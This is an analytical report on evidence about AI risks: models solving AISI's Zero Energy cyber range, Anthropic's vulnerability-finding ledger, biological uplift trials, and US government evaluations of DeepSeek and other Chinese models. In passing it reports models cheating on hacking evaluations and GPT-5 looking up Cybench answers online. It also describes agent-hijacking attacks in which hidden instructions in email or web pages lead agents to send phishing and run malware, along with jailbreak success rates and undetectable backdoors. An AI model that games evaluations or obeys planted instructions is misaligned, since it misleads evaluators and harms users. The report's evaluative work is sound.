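AISI had said in its April report that it needed ranges with better defenses. It spent five months designing, building and securing one, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find one they did not know about.

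On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
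| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The five months of human work that some news coverage compared with that run went into building the network, not attacking it. AISI was more struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

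Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits that AISI acknowledged:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so members of the public would not get the same results.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. The test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or cause real damage.
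- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the range required. That is fair as a statement about skill, but the same models might do worse against a real company, given the missing defenders and the setup error. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skill, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. A model that cheats can pass a test without having the skill being tested, so evaluators have to read through what the model did as well as count its successes.

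OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its own safety policy. One way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal. Within two weeks of the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI, a government laboratory, said its results supported the rating.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, which removes some of the doubt about simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results confirm a large jump in ability, but neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "elite".

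### Whether cheaper models can do the same

If a cheap model could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, withholding Mythos Preview would protect very little. AISI compared leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

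This comparison measured general hacking skill and did not test whether the open models could find the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The AI Security Institute also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap held, open models would reach the level Mythos Preview had reached in April between August and November 2026. Withholding a model would then give defenders months to prepare, rather than years.

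### Counting the flaws in real software

Anthropic publishes a list of the flaws it has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The list is a more direct check on the claim of thousands of unknown flaws than any simulated network. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has been auditing the list.

| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
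| Findings that Anthropic reports | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Besides the 217 fixed flaws, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

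Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic can examine. Anthropic acknowledged in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 it had by then. In November it put the share of real flaws at 94.2 percent. Garrity doubted that figure because of the duplicates and withdrawals. Withdrawals do count against it, but a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else also found, so it counts only against the claim that the flaw was unknown.

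The maintainers provide an independent check because they know their own code and gain nothing by flattering Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. This is a poor result, but it comes from one project, and maintainers have to do more of the checking themselves than they did with Anthropic's earlier reports.

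The low number of fixes is weaker evidence against the model than VulnCheck's headline suggests. Maintainers may be short of time, and Anthropic had been saying since May that verifying and patching flaws took longer than finding them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of the criticism was justified. He noted that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. The ledger supports the claim that Mythos Preview can find many real flaws, but outsiders still cannot tell how many of the findings are real or serious.

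### Whether attacks have followed

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI but attributes only 442 of the year's publicly cataloged flaws, about 0.5 percent, to Anthropic. Most of the increase must therefore come from elsewhere, including other companies' use of AI.

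Attackers have exploited about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, about the same share as before, but the total has doubled, so that is roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had exploited. At the general rate, it would be about six. These numbers are too small to show that publishing these flaws was safer than usual, and attackers may still exploit more of them.

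A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because attackers can use one flaw against a single victim or thousands. In September, five months after Anthropic's announcement, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He also notes that models from four companies had reached real systems in security tests during the summer, which is relevant to both their skill and whether people can control them. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had still not seen exploitation rise as fast as the discovery of flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

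Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes attackers combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models. The NCSC said these tools do make attackers more capable, because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But it said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

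So Anthropic was right that attackers would use AI, but the attacks the NCSC described did not depend on finding unknown flaws, the skill that made Mythos Preview alarming. No one has reported a cyberattack using AI that caused mass death or irreparable damage. Project Glasswing may be part of the reason, if its partners fixed the most dangerous flaws before attackers found them. The 217 fixes in the ledger are too few to establish this, and outsiders can't see most of the partners' own repairs. Anthropic has since made access easier. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company reorganized Glasswing and another program into three levels of access in October.

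AISI took about a week to confirm that Mythos Preview was a real advance. It took nearly eight months to show that any model could beat a hardened network, and by then it was testing OpenAI's models. AISI could run these tests only because the developers gave it access. Checking for harm is slower but depends less on the developers' permission. The NCSC hears from victims, VulnCheck can count exploited flaws, and curl's maintainers could reject Anthropic's reports without having used Mythos Preview.

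## Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon, because no responsible researcher would let one try. Claims about cyberattacks could be checked more directly, since AISI could build a network for AI models to attack and software maintainers could check whether a reported flaw was real. Tests of biological risk have to rely on proxies, and every proxy leaves out part of what a real attacker would have to do.

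### What each proxy test leaves out

Tests that come closer to measuring the actual danger generally take longer and cost more.

| Proxy test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | What a model knows | Whether a novice could draw out that knowledge and use it |
| Troubleshooting tests | Whether a model can explain why an experiment failed | Whether a novice could describe the fault, or fix it by hand |
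| Planning exercises | Whether people write better plans with a model than without | Practical skill, access to materials, persistence |
| Supervised laboratory work with harmless materials | Whether people can carry out basic procedures | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together |

AI models quickly passed the simpler tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Until then, companies could cite low scores as evidence that the danger was small, because a model that knows less than an expert is unlikely to give a novice expert-level help. But a high score doesn't prove that a model can give such help, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and a novice may not recognize a bad answer as an expert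 can.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how well novices could draw on the models' knowledge of biology. They gave eight sets of questions and computer exercises to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Those using leading models of mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices were not getting the most out of the models, which often did better alone.

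Ten of the study's participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and all participants knew which condition they were in. Despite these weaknesses, the large effect is good evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from a model, though the participants did no laboratory work.

### Planning exercises

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score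 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students.

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect any but a very large effect. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic ran its own planning trials before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for the six other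 developers it examined. These included OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old.

An online primer on the models, *Claude 4*, gives the scores as 25 percent, plus or minus 13, for the internet group and 63 percent, plus or minus 13, for the group with Opus 4. The ratio was 2.53, and Anthropic had set 2.8 as the level that would call for stricter safeguards. With groups this small, the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. If both scores were off by the full margin in opposite directions, it could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

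The trial suggests Opus 4 helped people write better plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this with a similar 2023 experiment, in which other researchers found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. But Anthropic calls such text-based trials "imperfect proxies", because they do not test whether anyone could get the materials or do the work.

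### A trial in a real laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment in which eight people followed basic procedures, and it saw no sign that Claude helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people had assumed, but eight people are too few to settle that.

The company then helped sponsor a much larger study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,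 and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The participants had to do five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Nobody gave them instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

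Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, and the trial cannot show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

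The partial results mildly favored AI. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants with AI found it less helpful by the end than they had in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

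The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio paid for the trial. Both advised on the design but had no control over it, and the researchers publicly registered their main measure of success before they began. These are good reasons to trust how the trial was run. The trial is also more credible because its main result did not support the warnings of Anthropic, one of the sponsors.

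Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in the METR essay that most specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to help more, and that the results led several to lower their estimates of the current risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

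### What newer models may have changed

The developers released four new frontier models during the trial, and the models it tested were out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year. He puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, which is small for an AI company, and thinks the main shortage is of people who can organize the trials.

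How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. A better model might help a lot if the AI gave them bad advice, but might not help much if they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND looked into this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

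The reanalysis focused on one task that began with a decision on paper and ended with hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41 percent, about double what the original count implied.

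Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers think a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but better answers are weaker evidence than a trial because they don't show whether novices would do better in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

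*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a later virology planning trial in which people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. The participants were trained biologists, so the result is only indirect evidence about novices, and a plan with four critical errors would still fail. The result does show that the models were improving at this kind of help within a few months.

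### Acting because the danger could not be ruled out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, which it called ASL-3. These included filters to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in conversations, and more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model. Anthropic said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed this protection.

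Anthropic's policy called for the stricter standard when a model reached a danger threshold, or when the company could not establish that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be safely below the threshold, but was not sure that Opus 4 was. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We’re not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that several other companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

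There is a good case for acting on this standard. A disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, while a filter that blocks a narrow range of questions costs fairly little. Suppose that p is the chance that an unprotected model would lead to an attack, H is the harm the attack would do, and s is the share of the risk that the safeguards remove. The safeguards are worth their cost C if

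p × s × H > C

If an attack that killed a million people had a one in 10,000 chance of happening, safeguards that halved the risk would save 50 lives on average. Good filters and good trials take months to build, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore wants companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. A company can remove safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and Anthropic said it might.

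The objection is that this standard shifts the burden of proof onto people who doubt the danger. A proxy test can't rule out a danger it doesn't fully reproduce. When a trial finds no clear effect, a believer can reply that the participants used the models badly, or that newer models are better. People made both replies to the Active Site trial, and both have some merit. But if believers can always give these replies, no result will count against the claim. The inequality doesn't help either, because no uplift trial measures p. If the chance of an attack were one in a hundred million, the same safeguards would save 0.005 lives on average.

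Resolution 1441 had made a similar demand of Iraq, but the consequences were very different. If Anthropic was mistaken, some scientists had legitimate questions refused, under a standard the company imposed on itself. "We cannot rule it out" is a reasonable ground for a minor, reversible precaution. It is a much weaker ground for forbidding other people to publish their models, and weaker still for any irreversible step.

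A company can also make the standard fairer by announcing in advance what result would lead it to relax its safeguards. Anthropic did part of this when it set the ratio of 2.8, but a trial with fewer than a dozen people per group was unlikely to give a clear answer. According to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company said in September 2026 that evaluations from the year before had shown its older models could not yet meaningfully help with dangerous biological research. If those models include Opus 4, Anthropic introduced the safeguards before the model posed the danger they were meant to prevent. Anthropic had allowed for this possibility, and it said its current models were more capable.

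### Telling a prevented attack from an imaginary one

No biological attack by a novice using AI is publicly known. Safeguards may have stopped one, the models may not have been useful enough, or nobody may have tried. Because such attacks are rare anyway, a year without one does little to show which explanation is right.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that might have served a weapons program. All five involved scientists, several with state support, so the cases do not bear directly on novices. Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate. It called the evidence from controlled tests "ambiguous" and wrote that the cases did not show an imminent biological threat from Claude's help.

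Some of the coverage was less careful. In *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, Vicens and Baptista (2026) wrote for Reuters that the company had broken up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons", which is more than Anthropic had claimed. The word "blocked" in the headline on Volz's article fits only some of the cases. In one, filters on the stronger models had pushed a researcher onto weaker ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In three others, Claude assisted with the research, largely because the work fell outside the filters, which target known weapons. Anthropic banned accounts, but in some cases only after the model had done much of what the user wanted.

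Experts disagreed about what the cases showed. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defense, read the report before publication and told Volz that these were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thought nobody could determine whether the research had any link to a weapons program. His reasons, quoted by Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, were that the pathogens were existing public health threats and that armies, including the American one, study diseases to protect their troops. A scientist could hide their identity from Anthropic to do secret weapons work, or because they were in a blocked country and wanted the best available tool.

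Koblentz has the better argument on the published evidence. To go further, an investigator would need to examine the researchers' publications, their funding and other signs of a weapons program. Outsiders cannot do this because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It had a fair reason, since naming them might have meant accusing innocent scientists. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic says things that "cannot be verified". The complaint is correct about these cases, though it does not show that Anthropic was wrong.

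Outsiders can more easily check whether a model could help at all. Anthropic and Active Site both ran their trials with safeguards switched off, so filters did not hide what the models could do. A larger trial with current models could show whether there is a danger for filters to prevent, even if no attack ever happens. Even with safeguards on, about 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models. It is therefore hard to argue that filters alone prevented attacks in mid-2025.

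No trial can show how many people would try to build a weapon. Companies can see some attempts in their users' conversations, and Anthropic points out that this gives them a view of real-world use that governments lack. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for publishing its findings. Gounder also quotes him warning that these efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy required developers to test their models for biological risks.

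## US government assessments of Chinese models and of AI as a threat

Anthropic and OpenAI issued warnings about their own models. On September 30, 2025, the US government published an assessment of models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and warned that they might pose a risk to national security. Of the AI cases, this one most resembles one state accusing another over weapons. But DeepSeek had already put its models online, so anyone who doubted the American findings could download them, whereas Powell's listeners at the Security Council could not obtain the weapons he said Iraq had.

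The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), carried out the assessment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had created CAISI that June out of the US AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

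NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

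The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. It was much narrower elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent, according to a table CAISI published that December.

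The gap between the models was wider on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models, and in a simulated office they sent phishing emails and ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

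DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

CAISI has also published evidence unfavorable to an American model. In transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online and none in which a DeepSeek model had. Those three cases could account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's score, and GPT-5 led DeepSeek V3.1 on the benchmark by more than 30 points.

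### How the Commerce Department presented it

Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff had been more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that they called the results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" and disclaimed any endorsement of the models they included.

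The Senate committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence behind them, and the same method can be applied to Lutnick's statements, which CAISI's tests only partly support. DeepSeek's models did trail US models, by a wide margin in hacking but only slightly in general knowledge. The tests did not support his warning about "foreign AI", because DeepSeek was the only foreign company whose models CAISI had tested.

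The claim about cost also became broader as it was repeated. CAISI found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, matched V3.1 at an average cost 35 percent lower. NIST wrote in a heading of its announcement that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) then reported that the American models in general cost about 35 percent less to operate.

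### The case against the findings, and for them

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complained that CAISI had used secret benchmarks, left out open models such as Meta's Llama, and tested for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also accused it of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which sends data nowhere.

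Some of this is wrong, because CAISI did include an American open-weight model, gpt-oss. Hartford calls that model "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but NIST's announcement gives only one combined figure for the American models, so readers cannot tell from it how gpt-oss did. Hartford also spends much of the essay denying that DeepSeek's models contain spyware, though CAISI had not reported finding any. He discloses that he has an interest in the matter. He makes models with the refusals removed, and a government that treats weak refusals as a security risk threatens that work.

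His point about the agency's purpose is stronger. CAISI now has a new name, and its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. That mission gives the agency a reason to rate foreign models poorly, so its measurements are worth checking, and several people have been in a position to check them.

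Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, defends CAISI's findings and cites two organizations outside the US government. The security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Both results are consistent with CAISI's, but neither organization repeated CAISI's tests.

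The defense also overstates CAISI's findings. It says CAISI has found that each new Chinese model aligns more closely with the Party, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin. But in December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and only 7 percent in English, and described the model as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

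### The later evaluations

CAISI kept testing Chinese models, and its later reports included more results that favored them.

| Published | Model | How it compared with American models | A result in its favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software | Little censorship outside Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
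| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Public hijacking attacks never succeeded |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Far behind the leaders in hacking | Finished AISI's range The Last Ones once in ten tries |

The cost result in the last column reversed a headline finding from the year before, and an agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would be unlikely to have published it.

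The estimate for DeepSeek V4 drew the most technical criticism. To combine its benchmarks, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if V4 would solve it half the time.

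Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the gap to three of the nine benchmarks V4 took: a set of hacking challenges, a private software test called PortBench, and a set of abstract puzzles. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on each of these and by at most seven on each of the other six. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally. The hacking challenges and the puzzles each made up a whole area and PortBench counted for half of another, so the three benchmarks carried half the total weight. Brand and Lambert also objected that CAISI ran the models in a simple setup instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use. They disagree about what better tests would show, and Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

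CAISI had committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, to rule out mistakes in how it was running the model. But counting abstract puzzles for as much as all of mathematics was a judgment, and another reasonable choice would have given a smaller gap. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar method on other benchmarks, puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months, close to AISI's four to seven months for hacking.

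CAISI contrasted its estimate of an eight-month lag with DeepSeek's published scores, which put V4 level with American models two months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" in its technical paper, which CAISI did not mention. DeepSeek and the US government therefore agreed that V4 was behind, and their estimates of the lag differed by a few months.

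The most thorough of the later evaluations is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and the model's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without it. CAISI accepted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model for coding. Z.ai had also placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

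GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did and never refused to help write software exploits. In these safety tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' extra filters, but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded files, without any filters Z.ai may add to its own service. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is still fair for judging the risk of misuse, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it the same way, but it is less fair for judging how much care each company takes.

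### What a download lets outsiders check

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A skeptic can therefore download R1, run the public benchmarks and compare the results with CAISI's. Readers of the Iraq Estimate could not check its claims this way, because they could not interview Curveball. However, the largest models, such as V4 Pro with its 1.6 trillion parameters, run only on expensive hardware, which limits who can check them.

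Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private tests, so they have to trust its results. Two of the three benchmarks behind V4's large gap were not public. CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests secret, because developers may train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates its ability. The hijacking test has also become harder to check. In 2025 CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework, but by 2026 it was using its own private benchmark.

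The results for the American models in each comparison are also harder to check than those for the Chinese models. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5.5, and CAISI measured its abilities on a version that had some safeguards switched off and is not available to the public.

A second government can fill part of this gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 lagged well behind the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The two institutes warned that their estimate of its overall hacking skill came from a single benchmark. AISI does not answer to Lutnick, but Britain is a close American ally, so its involvement may not persuade Beijing.

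As another check, Hartford suggests running DeepSeek's model at home with a network monitor to confirm that it sends nothing. This would refute a claim that the files secretly transmit data. It would not reveal whether the model writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet, or whether it was trained to misbehave on a hidden signal. Tim Fist told the House science committee that developers can build such backdoors into models and that "we have no good way of detecting" them. An accusation that a model contains a backdoor would be about as hard to refute as the claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

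Rerunning a test also cannot reveal a result that the government withheld. The former official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. Leaders who can withhold results can also choose which ones to release and when, and every number they publish might still be correct. That choice could matter a great deal, because the same essay proposes using CAISI's tests as the basis for barring American firms from hosting Chinese models.

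### AI in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The US intelligence agencies publish a joint list of threats each year. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 edition to the Senate on March 18. The list is harder to check than CAISI's work because the public version gives the agencies' judgments without the intelligence behind them.

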